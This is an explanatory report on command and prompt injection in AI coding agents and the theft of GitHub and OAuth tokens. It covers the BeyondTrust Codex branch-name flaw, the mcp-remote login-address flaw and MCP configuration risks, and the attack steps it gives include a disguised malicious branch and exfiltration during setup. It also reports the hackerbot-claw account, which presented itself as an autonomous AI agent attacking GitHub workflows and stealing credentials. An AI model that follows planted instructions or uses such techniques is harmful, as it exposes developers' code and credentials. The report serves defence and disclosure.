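# Command injection in AI coding assistants and the theft of developers' OAuth tokens

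## How coding agents run commands and hold GitHub tokens

Coding agents, such as the widely used Codex from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic, are AI assistants that use tools to read files, run commands and change code. Earlier assistants only suggested text for a programmer to accept or reject. Much of the code that agents work on is stored on the code host GitHub in repositories, which are folders of code with a history of every change. An agent needs a credential to fetch a private repository or to send changes back to any repository. This is usually a token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password.

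Many of these strings are OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets a person approve an app once, in a browser. The service then gives the app a token, so the app never learns the password. GitHub issues "bearer" tokens, which means it accepts them from anyone who has them. A thief who copies one can use it without a password until it expires or someone revokes it.

In 2025, thieves took OAuth tokens from Salesloft, a company that sells software for sales teams, and used them to enter accounts that its customers had connected to that software. The tokens were the main way in, and the breach compromised more than 700 organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. The breach didn't involve a coding agent, but a GitHub token is arguably worse to lose, because one with write access lets the thief change code that other people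 install.

### From request to pull request

Suppose a developer asks Codex, running in OpenAI's cloud, to fix a failing test on a particular branch, a named line of work inside a repository. The harness is the ordinary software between the developer and the model. It passes text to the model, checks the model's requests and carries them out. Anthropic also calls Claude Code a harness around its Claude models.

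According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the harness begins with a setup stage, in which it prepares a container (a closed-off environment with its own files and processes), fetches the code at the branch the developer named, and runs scripts that install whatever the project needs. If the repository is private, the fetch needs a GitHub token, so the harness uses a credential before the model reads the task. The setup scripts may also need the team's own secrets, such as the password to a private package store. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent stage, when the model works. Ordinary environment variables, which are named values that programs in the container can read, stay for the whole task, so the agent can read a key that a team stores as a variable instead of a secret.

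Once the agent stage begins, the harness sends the model the developer's request, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as the shell. The shell is a program that reads a line of text and runs it as commands, for example to start the test suite. The harness runs the command, collects the output and adds it to the prompt for the next round, as InfoQ (2026) explains for Codex. To fix a failing test, the agent might run the tests, read the error, find the source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

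The model only writes text, and the harness does everything that touches the machine, using whatever permissions it has. The harness can also check actions before they run. Claude Code's manual mode asks the developer before each file edit and shell command. In its auto mode, now the usual starting mode in the terminal, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Developers can also keep an allowlist of commands that run without approval. As a result, many of the commands in a long task run without a person having looked at them.

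Running tests doesn't require a GitHub token. But if one remains from the fetch, in a variable or in the settings of Git (the program that manages a repository's history), any command in the agent stage may be able to read it. Every round also requires a separate credential to authorise requests to the AI service. At the end, the agent presents its answer with a diff, a line-by-line account of what it changed. The developer can then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the project. Pushing the changes and opening the pull request require a GitHub token with write access.

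### How a shell misreads data

Some of the text that passes through this machinery comes from outsiders, and some of that ends up in command lines. Command injection is a flaw by which text meant as data runs as a command. Branch names make a good example, since the harness has to hand one to Git. Suppose it builds the command by pasting the name into a template:

```
git switch NAME
```

For a branch called `main` this works. Now suppose the field for the name holds `main; echo hello`. The shell receives this line:

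```
git switch main; echo hello
```

A semicolon ends one command and starts another. The shell switches to `main`, then runs `echo hello`, which prints the word "hello". Nothing in the finished line marks where the harness's text ends and the outsider's begins. Git allows semicolons in branch names but not spaces, and a harness that takes the name from a web request may never check it against Git's rules. Printing a word is harmless, but a command in the same position could read a token. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust retrieved GitHub tokens through a flaw of this kind in Codex, and that OpenAI has since fixed it.

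The sound repair is to leave the shell out. An operating system lets one program start another with a list of separate arguments:

```
["git", "switch", "main; echo hello"]
```

The third item is now a single argument, whatever characters it contains. Git looks for a branch with that name, finds none and stops with an error, without printing the word.

Many programs still use a shell but put quotation marks around the name. The line `git switch 'main; echo hello'` is safe, but a name that itself contains a single quotation mark closes the quotation early, and the shell interprets whatever follows as code. Double quotation marks protect less, because a Unix shell that meets `"$(echo hello)"` still runs the `echo` and inserts its output. Library functions can escape special characters, but each suits one family of shells (Python's `shlex.quote` is for Unix shells, and Windows has other rules),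 and a line that passes through two shells in turn loses a layer of quoting at each. Quoting can work, but it is fragile because programmers have to get all of this right everywhere outside text enters a command, and a single mistake is enough to allow an injection.

Passing arguments separately still leaves a smaller gap, because most command-line programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. If the branch name is `--help`, then `["git", "switch", "--help"]` opens a manual page instead of switching branches. The outsider's text changes what Git does, even though no shell is involved and no second command runs. Security researchers call this argument injection, and it can be serious because some programs have options that write files or start other programs. The usual remedy is a marker after which the program treats nothing as an option. For most programs the marker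 is two hyphens. Git also has `--end-of-options`, because some Git commands already use two hyphens to separate branch names from file names. A harness can also refuse any name that begins with a hyphen.

### How a model follows planted text

Prompt injection is a different failure, in which someone plants text where a model will read it and the model follows the instructions in it. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct injection, where the attacker's text enters the user's input or the standing instructions, from indirect injection, where the text is in outside content such as a web page.

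A coding agent reads a lot of outside content. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists issue reports, pull request comments, documentation files, release notes for third-party packages and error messages. In a typical attack, an outsider opens an issue on a public repository and hides instructions in it. When a developer asks the agent to fix that issue, the agent has to read it, which puts the hidden instructions in its prompt.

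In command injection, the shell works as designed and the mistake is in the harness, where a programmer can fix it for every possible input. Nobody has an equivalent fix for a model. The developer's request, the stranger's issue and the output of the last command all reach the model as text, and whether it acts on a given sentence depends on its training and the surrounding words. Vendors can train models to resist malicious instructions and can filter out some attempts. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't give the guarantee that passing input as a separate argument does.

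Prompt injection can still lead an agent to run a command in more than one way. In the simplest case, the planted text tells the model to run a command, the model requests it from its terminal tool, and the harness runs it. Strictly speaking, this is not command injection, because the shell ran the line as written and perfect quoting would have changed nothing. The planted text may also lead the model to pass a particular value, such as a file path or a search term, to a tool that looks harmless and that inserts the value into a command line. This is command injection in the full sense, and it matters because a harness may let a search tool run without approval on the assumption that searching is harmless. The vulnerable tool may also come from outside the vendor. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools and data, and these connectors can have injection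 flaws themselves.

Lee and Kim's group tested how often such chains work in eight coding agents. They read the traffic between each agent and its model through a proxy and reverse-engineered the software where they could. All eight agents had at least one way for an outsider to plant text. The group found 15 security issues. By combining them, they ran arbitrary commands through five of the agents and copied out arbitrary data through four, with no action or approval by the user. They withheld the products' names while disclosure was under way, and the versions date from 2025, so the five-in-eight figure is a poor guide to the agents on sale now. It is still decent evidence that agents from many vendors could be made to run commands through planted text.

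### What each credential opens

How much an injected command can steal depends on which credentials it finds. GitHub lists nine kinds that programs can use. A user access token lets an app act as a particular person, while an installation token lets an app act as itself in the repositories where someone has installed it. Developers create personal access tokens by hand, and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. GitHub also creates a `GITHUB_TOKEN` for each CI job, an automated task that a code host runs when something happens in a repository.

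The AI company issues its own sign-in token, which is separate from the GitHub token. People get one by logging in through a browser, as OpenAI's *Authentication* explains for Codex. Unattended scripts use other kinds of token, which Anthropic's *Authentication* and OpenAI's *Access tokens* describe.

| Credential | Acts as | Reaches | Lasts | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access token | The person who approved the app | Only what the person and the app can both reach | 8 hours by default; its refresh token, 6 months | GitHub |
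| Installation token | The app | Every repository in the installation, with all the app's permissions, unless the app asks for less | 1 hour | GitHub |
| Personal access token (classic) | The person who made it | All repositories in the organisations the person has access to, and all personal ones, within the chosen scopes | No expiry unless the person sets one; GitHub removes it after a year without use | GitHub |
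| Personal access token (fine-grained) | The person who made it | One owner's repositories, all or selected, with specific permissions; can also read public repositories | Up to a year, or no expiry; GitHub removes it after a year without use | GitHub |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The GitHub app behind the CI job | The repository that contains the job's workflow | Until the job ends: at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines, 24 on the customer's own | GitHub |
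| Codex browser sign-in | The person who signed in | Codex, under that person's ChatGPT account | Codex renews it during use | OpenAI |
| Codex access token for scripts | The ChatGPT workspace user who made it | Codex runs in that user's name | From 1 day to no expiry | OpenAI |
| Claude Code token for scripts | The subscriber who made it | Model requests only | 1 year | Anthropic |

A user access token opens only the repositories that both the app and the person can reach. If the app can reach repositories A and B, and the person can reach B and C, the token opens only B. This rule limits the token for a junior developer whose app is installed on few repositories, but for a senior engineer at a company that has installed the app everywhere, the overlap may be most of the company's code. An app's owner can also turn off token expiry, though GitHub strongly discourages it.

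An app that requests an installation token without naming repositories gets access to every repository in the installation, even if its task concerns only one. The token lasts an hour, which is long enough for a script to use it. According to SecurityWeek, the token in the Codex flaw expired quickly, but an automated attack could still have stolen and used it first. Short lifetimes mostly protect against a thief who finds an old token in a log.

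`GITHUB_TOKEN` is the narrowest of the GitHub credentials by default. A push made with it does not start further workflow runs. GitHub intends this limit to prevent endless loops, and it also closes off one way for an intruder to spread. But nobody can revoke the token by hand. GitHub's emergency measures for large customers, such as deleting all user tokens at once, do not affect `GITHUB_TOKEN` or installation tokens, so a security team has to wait for the tokens to expire, uninstall the app or turn off the automation.

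Anthropic's one-year sign-in token would let a thief run up usage but do little else. OpenAI warns that anyone with a Codex access token can start Codex runs as the person who created it.

### Where agents run, and what a sandbox limits there

A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Agents run in the vendor's container, on the developer's own machine or in a CI job, and "sandbox" means rather different protection in each.

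Codex cloud runs commands in OpenAI's containers, not on the developer's laptop. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes these containers as isolated from the host system and from unrelated data, with the agent stage offline unless the customer turns on internet access. Setup scripts, which run before the model starts work, have full internet access, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. A command injected during setup therefore runs with the network open and at a time when a GitHub token has to be in use somewhere.

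In its cloud, Anthropic keeps the GitHub token out of the container. It stores the token on its own servers, and a proxy, a go-between for network traffic, adds it to requests after they leave the session's machine. Git inside the sandbox has only a special-purpose credential that the proxy accepts. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks the Git operation before adding the real token, for instance by confirming that a push goes to the configured branch. An injected command could still misuse the proxy for anything it permits, but could not steal the GitHub token. OpenAI now gives similar advice to companies that build on its agent service. Because code written by the agent can read the key in its environment, OpenAI recommends keeping other companies' credentials outside, with a broker that adds them to approved requests.

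On a developer's machine, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could, according to Anthropic, including programs already signed in to GitHub. Ordinary file permissions do little to protect credentials from these commands, because without a sandbox they run under the developer's own account. On Linux, for example, Claude Code's login is stored in a file that only that account can read, so the agent's commands can read it too.

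Codex and Claude Code both use operating system features to sandbox programs that would otherwise have full access. Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files and network resources Claude's shell commands can access. It does not work on native Windows, and Anthropic cautions that it does not cover everything that runs in a session. For example, according to University of Vermont guidance updated in August 2026, the sandbox's file rules apply to shell commands and any programs they start, but not to the built-in file-reading tool, which has separate permission rules. If an administrator blocks a credentials file only in the sandbox's rules, that tool can still read it.

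A sandbox's limits on writing files matter as well as its limits on reading them. Anthropic warns that if a command can write to the shell's startup files or to folders that hold programs, it can plant code that runs later, in a different security context, when the developer or another process uses those files. Network limits add separate protection, because a command that has read a token still needs a way to send it out.

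GitHub's hosted runners start each CI job on a fresh virtual machine, which protects other jobs and GitHub's own systems from whatever happens inside. It doesn't protect the secrets the job needs, because those are inside the virtual machine too. OWASP describes review bots that act on pull requests with access to an organisation's secrets, so a malicious pull request can steer the agent into leaking them or altering the build. OWASP calls this a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider without authority gets a program to use its own authority on the outsider's behalf. Often nobody is present in a CI job to approve or refuse the agent's commands.

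The useful limits in a CI job are therefore mostly the ones inside it: which secrets the agent's step receives, what `GITHUB_TOKEN` may do, which tools the agent can call and whose text it reads. OWASP recommends that a bot that only reviews code have no deployment keys and no write access to secrets. OpenAI tells customers to use Codex access tokens only on trusted runners, and says that public CI and pull requests from forks (copies of a repository that outsiders control) can expose a token.

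## OpenAI Codex: a branch name that ran as a command

On 16 December 2025, Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, told OpenAI that a branch name could run as a command inside Codex's cloud containers and steal the GitHub token there. OpenAI made its last reported fix at the end of January, and BeyondTrust published the research on 30 March 2026.

### From the task request to the token

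To start a cloud task on the ChatGPT website, a developer chooses a repository and a branch and types a prompt. The website then sends OpenAI's servers a request that includes an environment identifier and the branch name (Apostol, 2026, *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection*). Tyler Jespersen of Phantom Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, located the flaw in this request. Whoever wrote the request could put commands in the branch field, and OpenAI's servers did not check or clean the text before using it.

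The text then reached a shell in the container that OpenAI prepares for each task. This happened during setup, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), and specifically during cloning, when Git copies the repository into the container, according to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*. The security vendor SecurityV0 (2026) says the harness pasted the branch name into a `git clone` command without quoting it. This is the same mistake as in the `git switch` example above. The model played no part in it because it had not started work.

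A common way to give Git the token it needs for cloning is to put it in the repository's URL, where a user name and password would go. Git saves that URL in the new copy's settings so that it can fetch and push later. According to Apostol, Codex worked this way, so a command running in the container could get the URL from Git and read the token in plain text.

The researchers got the token out of the container in two ways. In one, the injected command wrote the address to a file, and the researchers asked the Codex agent to return the file's contents, so the token appeared in the task's output. In the other, the command sent the token over the network. TechRadar's *The invisible threat hidden in clear view* reported that the researchers received it on a simple web server they had set up at Amazon.

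So far the researchers had shown that the flaw existed, but they had stolen only their own tokens, because the container holds the token of the person who sends the request. To steal someone else's token, an attacker had to get the command into a task that person started, or start a task as that person.

### Why the sandbox started too late

In the agent stage, Codex works offline by default and without the team's own secrets. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, since a model that follows planted instructions has access to little worth stealing and no direct way to send it out. But the command in the branch name ran in the setup stage, before those limits applied.

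OpenAI's documentation confirms that the network is open during setup. *AI Security*, a forum post by hasamba that summarises BeyondTrust's report, says the company found the same when it ran its tests. All traffic leaving the container passes through a proxy that OpenAI runs for security and to prevent abuse, but the token still reached the researchers' server. Customers would have been no safer if they had kept the agent offline or given it a strict allowlist of web addresses, because those settings apply only to the agent stage.

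It is less certain that the GitHub token was gone by the agent stage. OpenAI's published rule that secrets are removed before that stage covers secrets that a customer adds to an environment. It doesn't mention the GitHub token, which Codex obtains for itself. There is indirect evidence that Codex removed the token too. BeyondTrust found it only "briefly visible", in SecurityWeek's words, and the researchers saved it to a file. If it had still been in Git's settings when the agent started, they could have asked the agent to print it, without injecting anything.

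Saving the token to a file worked because the setup and agent stages share a disk. OpenAI runs setup scripts in a separate shell session from the agent's, so variables that a script sets normally don't carry over to the agent. Files do carry over, so that the packages installed during setup remain available. Deleting a secret between the stages therefore doesn't remove copies that an earlier command saved to disk.

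The token could also get out in the agent's answer, which network limits could not block because it returns to the user through OpenAI's own service. But the answer goes to the person who started the task, so an attacker who had planted a branch name in a colleague's task would never see it and needed the open network of the setup stage to steal the token.

OpenAI stores a prepared container for up to 12 hours and checks out the requested branch whenever a new task resumes it, so the harness handles a branch name again on later tasks. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the stored container. A command that altered the container before OpenAI stored it might therefore have affected colleagues who never chose the malicious branch, though none of the press accounts describes BeyondTrust trying this.

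### Three ways to reach other people's tokens

The researchers first extended the attack by moving the command from the request into the repository. An attacker creates a branch whose name contains the command and waits for someone to choose that branch in Codex. Git forbids ordinary spaces in branch names, so the researchers used a substitute that the shell turns into a space when it runs the line. To hide the command from the person choosing the branch, they padded the name with 94 ideographic spaces, a wide blank character from East Asian typography that Git accepts. SC Media reported that Codex's interface then showed only `main`, the usual name for a project's principal branch.

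Every Codex user who ran a task on the disguised branch would have had a token stolen. TechRadar noted that an attacker with the right permissions could also make it the repository's default branch, which would affect users who never looked at the branch list. Creating a branch in a shared repository requires write access, and normally only administrators can change the default branch on GitHub. The attacker therefore had to be an insider, someone who had taken over an insider's account, or the owner of a repository that other people used with Codex.

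An insider with write access can already change the code in that repository, but the attack gained them access to whatever else the victims could open. In a post that The Hacker News quoted, Kinnaird McQuade, BeyondTrust's chief security architect, described this as "read/write access to a victim's entire codebase". That is true where a company has installed Codex's GitHub app on all its repositories. Elsewhere, the thief gets only the repositories that both the victim and the app can reach.

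The second extension used Codex's code reviews, which can start automatically when someone opens a pull request or when someone mentions @codex in a comment. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a mention that asks for anything other than a review starts a cloud task, and Codex can push a fix to the branch if it has permission. BeyondTrust prepared a malicious branch, opened a pull request and mentioned Codex in a comment. Codex started a review container, the branch name ran as a command there, and the researchers' server received an installation token.

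This attack required a malicious branch, a pull request and a repository where Codex answers comments. No developer had to select the branch from a menu. But the researchers ran the test in their own repository, so it doesn't show whether a stranger could have attacked a public project from a branch in a fork. The answer may have varied by project, because OpenAI's *Admin Setup* describes a setting for whether reviews run for all of a repository's contributors.

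VPN Central's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* says installation tokens give broader access than user tokens. That is true under GitHub's defaults, but if Codex requested a token for only the repository under review, the stolen token gave the attacker much less access.

The third extension started on a developer's computer, where the Codex programs keep a login in a file called `auth.json`. An attacker who had copied that file (a later section covers this theft) could contact OpenAI's servers as the developer. In the fullest account, from VPN Central, the researchers then fetched the developer's task history and found GitHub tokens in the container logs. The tokens expired quickly, so old logs would have been of limited use. But the attacker could also use the login to repeat the original attack, as SiliconANGLE reported, and that would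 yield a fresh token. This route required access to the developer's machine but not to any repository.

| Route | What the attacker needed | What the attacker got | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted request | A Codex account connected to GitHub | The attacker's own user access token | In the repository's address, inside the task container |
| Disguised branch | Write access to a repository that others use with Codex, and a user who runs a task on the branch | That user's access token | In the repository's address, inside that user's task container |
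| Comment on a pull request | A malicious branch, a pull request, and a repository where Codex answers comments | An installation token | Inside the code-review container |
| Stolen Codex login | A copy of `auth.json` from a developer's computer | The developer's GitHub tokens | In the logs of earlier tasks, or in the container of a new one |

Some later accounts confuse these credentials. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026), for example, says the injected command read the GitHub token from `auth.json` inside the container, which combines two separate findings. The GitHub token was in OpenAI's cloud, as part of the repository's address, while `auth.json` was on the developer's own machine and held credentials for OpenAI's services. Apostol lists these as API keys, ID, access and refresh tokens, and an account identifier.

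Revoking a GitHub token doesn't end a stolen Codex session, and the thief can use that session to get another token. Signing out of Codex may leave a stolen GitHub token working until it expires.

### Which versions of Codex the flaw affected

The published findings don't support the idea that a branch name could run commands on a developer's laptop, though the list of affected products in news reports may suggest it. The reports named the ChatGPT website, the Codex command-line program, the Codex software development kit (SDK, a set of components for building tools on Codex) and the extension for code editors.

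The faulty step was in Codex's cloud service, where a shell in a new container received a branch name from a web request. OpenAI's containers run code reviews and tasks from the website, the iPhone app and Slack. Customers can use the SDK to build similar workflows on their own infrastructure. The desktop app, command-line program and editor extension run the agent on the developer's computer.

The other three products were "affected" in the sense of the third extension. They leave a login on the machine that an attacker could use to reach the faulty service. This is SiliconANGLE's explanation for the wider list, and it fits OpenAI's division between local and cloud use. A developer who used only the local program and had never connected Codex to GitHub had no GitHub token in OpenAI's cloud to steal. There were probably many such developers, because OpenAI doesn't require the GitHub connection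 for local use.

The local program's defences were therefore also irrelevant to this attack. Vaughan recommends five of them, including the operating system sandbox, a filter on environment variables and an allowlist of network addresses, but none controls what happens while OpenAI sets up a container in its own cloud. They are reasonable precautions against other attacks, such as those that exploit the separate flaws in the local program described in a later section.

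### Fixes, severity and signs of use

BeyondTrust reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. The fullest list of dates is in hasamba's summary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| 23 December 2025 | OpenAI releases a first fix for the command injection |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI fixes the way a branch name could break out of its place in a shell command |
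| 30 January 2026 | OpenAI strengthens that protection and reduces the access of the GitHub token |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI rates the flaw Critical, Priority 1, and agrees to publication |
| 30 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |

Several outlets treat 5 February as the date of the repair. The Hacker News, for instance, describes the flaw as patched as of that day. But hasamba's list dates the last fix to 30 January, and SC Media and VPN Central also say the work ended in January. Customers were safe from the flaw for the 59 days between that fix and publication, but they couldn't have known that they had been exposed to it.

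OpenAI worked both to prevent the injection and to limit the damage from a stolen token. SiliconANGLE lists better input checks, stronger escaping of special characters, and tighter limits on where tokens appear in containers, what they can do and how long they last. Vaughan writes that OpenAI stopped pasting values into command lines and passed them as separate arguments instead, which would be the sound fix, but CSO Online, which he cites, reports only that OpenAI hardened how commands are constructed. Escaping is fragile, and three rounds of fixes in under six weeks would be typical of it. If OpenAI did rely on escaping, the token limits matter more, because they still help when someone finds a branch name that gets past the filter.

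According to SecurityV0, the flaw has no CVE number because the faulty code ran only on OpenAI's servers, the source is closed, and OpenAI handled the report through Bugcrowd. CVE numbers mostly help people find out whether their own copy of a product needs an update, and nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of this code. A flaw in how the local Codex program handles arguments to Git commands did receive a number, CVE-2026-19591, as Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) records. Because the server flaw has no number, a company that tracks its exposure through CVE lists would have had to learn from the press about the most serious rating OpenAI is known to have given a Codex flaw of this kind.

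CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026), citing BeyondTrust's post, reports no sign that anyone used the flaw before OpenAI fixed it, and adds that OpenAI did not immediately respond to its questions. This is fairly weak reassurance, because the commands would have run in OpenAI's cloud, where, as TechRadar points out, a customer's antivirus software and firewalls can't detect them. OpenAI is best placed to search for old attempts. A customer can check GitHub's records for activity in a developer's name that the developer doesn't recognise, and its own repositories for branch names with odd blank characters, although an attacker could have deleted the branch afterwards.

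### An ordinary flaw in an unusual place

CSO Online called flaws of this type "classic" command injection, which fairly describes the cause. Any web service that clones repositories through a shell could have had the same flaw, even without a language model. In this case, the model didn't misread anything or follow a planted instruction.

Others had made the same mistake in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running CI jobs. Projects define these jobs in files called workflows, which can include placeholders for details such as the branch name. GitHub fills in the placeholders before the shell reads the script, so a branch name inserted into a script can run as a command. In *CVE-2023-49291 and More*, the security researcher Khan (2024) found this error in `tj-actions/branch-names`, a ready-made workflow component for handling branch names. Any project that used it in a workflow with certain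 triggers let outsiders run code through a branch name. The flaw received a critical rating and a CVE number two years before BeyondTrust's report.

Attackers were using the same technique against ordinary workflows before BeyondTrust published its research. Between 21 and 28 February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked open-source projects from Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog, Aqua Security and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It ran code on several targets and stole credentials that had write permission, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). The attempt on Microsoft's `ai-discovery-agent` repository used a branch name and took place on 27 February, according to Orca Security. The attempt on a Datadog repository used a file name instead.

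The security company StepSecurity, which disclosed the campaign, found that the account tried to run the same malicious script on every target, using a different technique for each. The worst result was at Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used security scanner, where StepSecurity reported a compromise of the full repository. A notice on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) attributed the attacks to common misconfigurations: some workflows ran code from strangers' forks with the project's own privileges, some put unchecked input into shell scripts, and some didn't check who had triggered them.

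AI may have helped carry out these attacks. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. In a description of its method that StepSecurity read, it said it used an index of 9 classes of flaw, with 47 sub-patterns, to scan repositories, confirm weaknesses and attack them. InfoQ presents the claim that the attacker was an AI agent as fact in its headline. Datadog, one of the targets, describes the attacker as "embodied as an AI agent", though a picture caption in the same article says that the attacker claimed to be one. A person with a good script could have done much of the same, and the workflows would have been just as vulnerable without AI.

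These attacks were also easier to start than the one that used a disguised Codex branch. Anyone with a GitHub account can fork a public project, name a branch in the fork and open a pull request, so an attacker who finds a vulnerable workflow needs no permission from the project. The Codex attacks on other people required a stolen login or write access to a repository the victims used, unless the review feature also accepted requests from outsiders.

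The objection is right about how the command got in, but weaker on why the command was worth injecting, which depends on the credentials it could reach. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Khan describes a workflow of the web framework Angular that pasted a branch name into a shell, a textbook injection flaw. The job had a read-only token and no secrets, so an injected command could do almost nothing directly, and Khan had to go through the build cache shared by the project's jobs to turn it into a serious attack. Codex could not easily have worked with so little access, because it exists to change code and open pull requests on a person's behalf. SC Media explains that its tokens had broad permissions by default for this reason. According to hasamba's summary, the tokens could reach workflows and an organisation's private resources as well as code.

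Some ordinary CI jobs also hold powerful tokens, and hackerbot-claw stole some of them. The difference is one of degree, because agents normally hold such tokens and create more occasions to use them. A comment to a colleague that happens to mention @codex is enough to start a container with a credential inside.

Judging from the design, AI probably also influenced where OpenAI put its defences. The agent stage, which has no secrets and a closed network, is built for a model that might misbehave. The setup stage seemed routine and kept both the network and the token. Canyon Road, a company that sells software to restrict what agents can do, argues that setup should count as execution like any other and that the damage came from the authority the shell inherited. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but BeyondTrust's results support it. The same injected command would have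 been far less useful to a thief if the token could only read one repository and the network reached only GitHub and the package stores. Canyon Road also concedes that its product could not have helped here, because customers can't install anything beneath a container that OpenAI runs.

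## mcp-remote and the Codex login file: sign-in tokens on developers' machines

BeyondTrust could also start its attack on Codex from a developer's own computer by reusing a login that the Codex programs had saved there. Desktop agents save logins so that people don't have to sign in each time they open the program. Attackers can target either the sign-in itself or the file that stores the login.

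### From the browser to the disk

To sign in, the agent opens a web browser at the service's login page. The developer logs in and approves the agent's access. The service then redirects the browser, with a one-time code, to an address on the developer's computer where the agent is listening. The agent exchanges the code for tokens and writes them to disk.

Another program on the computer might intercept the authorization code on its way to the agent. To guard against this, agents commonly generate a random secret before opening the browser and at first send the service only a hash of it, from which nobody can practically recover the secret. The agent reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, so a thief who has only the code can't exchange it for tokens. This doesn't protect the tokens once they are issued, and they usually work for anyone who copies them from the disk.

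The exchange usually produces two tokens. The agent sends the access token, which expires fairly soon, with every request. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the agent sends it only to the login service to get a new access token. A thief who copies only the access token has to act before it expires. As long as the service accepts a stolen refresh token, the thief can keep getting new access tokens without a password or a login page that might alert the victim.

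Some services issue a new refresh token at each use and cancel the old one. If a thief and the owner have copies of the same token, the second to use it gets an error, which can reveal the theft. This works less well if the owner has stopped using the agent, because only the thief is then using the token.

### A login address that ran as a command

mcp-remote is a small program that connects desktop AI apps to MCP servers on other machines. When MCP appeared in November 2024, its servers ran on the same computer as the app, and apps such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf could connect only to those. mcp-remote acts as a local server and forwards the traffic over the web. It had more than 437,000 downloads, by BeyondMachines' count, when the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in it in July 2025.

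A user adds a remote server by writing its web address in the app's settings. The app then launches mcp-remote, which contacts the server. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces what happens next on Windows:

1. The server replies that the user must log in.
2. mcp-remote asks the server for the address of its login page.
3. An honest server returns a web address. A hostile one returns text that contains a command.
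4. mcp-remote passes the text to `open`, a ready-made component that opens web addresses in the browser.
5. `open` puts the text between double quotation marks in a line for PowerShell, a Windows shell, and runs the line.

PowerShell, like a Unix shell, evaluates certain expressions inside double quotation marks, so the command in the address runs. `open` encodes the whole line before passing it to PowerShell, which avoids quoting problems on the way, but PowerShell then decodes the line and interprets it as code.

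mcp-remote had already parsed the address, and for a while this held the researchers back. Web addresses can't contain spaces, so the parser rejected or encoded them, and the researchers could start programs but not give them arguments. They then found a form of address that the parser left alone, which gave them full control. The parser could tell whether the text was a valid address, but not whether it was safe to put in a shell command.

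On macOS and Linux, `open` doesn't use a shell. JFrog could still start programs there, because an address can point to a file as well as a web page, but it had little control over their arguments. JFrog thought further research might achieve more.

The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. It exposed anyone who used an affected version to connect to a malicious or hijacked server. It also exposed anyone who connected to a legitimate server over plain HTTP, because an attacker on the same network could replace the server's responses. JFrog considers this a likely scenario inside company networks, where people tend to trust local servers and skip encryption.

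JFrog rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10. INCIBE-CERT, a Spanish security response centre, describes a simple network attack that needs no account on the victim's machine but does need some action by the user. In practice, that action is adding the server or starting an app that already lists it. The user never has to log in or approve anything, because the command runs when the login page should open. The official CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists exploitation as "none", but that entry dates from the day of disclosure, so it is weak evidence about later attacks.

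An injected command ran with the developer's own permissions, so a developer who tried to connect to one service could lose the saved logins for all the others. Besides the update, JFrog recommends connecting only to trusted servers over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. HTTPS stops an attacker on the network, but it doesn't help if the server's owner is hostile. The sound fix for any program that opens login pages is to accept only web addresses and start the browser without a shell. Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf can now connect to remote servers directly, but the fix still matters because these apps also have to handle login addresses that a server supplies.

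### Commands in connector settings

Local MCP servers have a different problem. To start one, the app runs a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with the new program through standard input and output (STDIO). In 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this design puts everyone who builds on MCP at risk. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it a "critical, systemic vulnerability". The company's technical report says that Anthropic's MCP toolkits pass configuration text directly to command execution in every programming language they support.

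On a developer's own machine this is hardly a flaw, since someone who can edit the settings can usually run commands anyway. It becomes dangerous when outsiders can write the settings. For example, if a web service lets customers add MCP servers through a form and passes what they type to the toolkit, any customer can run commands on the service's machines. Settings can also arrive inside a repository, which the next section covers.

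OX's researchers told ITPro that they had run commands on the live services of six companies, according to *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They also went through more than 30 disclosures, which led to 10 CVEs rated critical or high. Flowise, one of the affected products, had tried to filter the commands, but the filter failed, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*.

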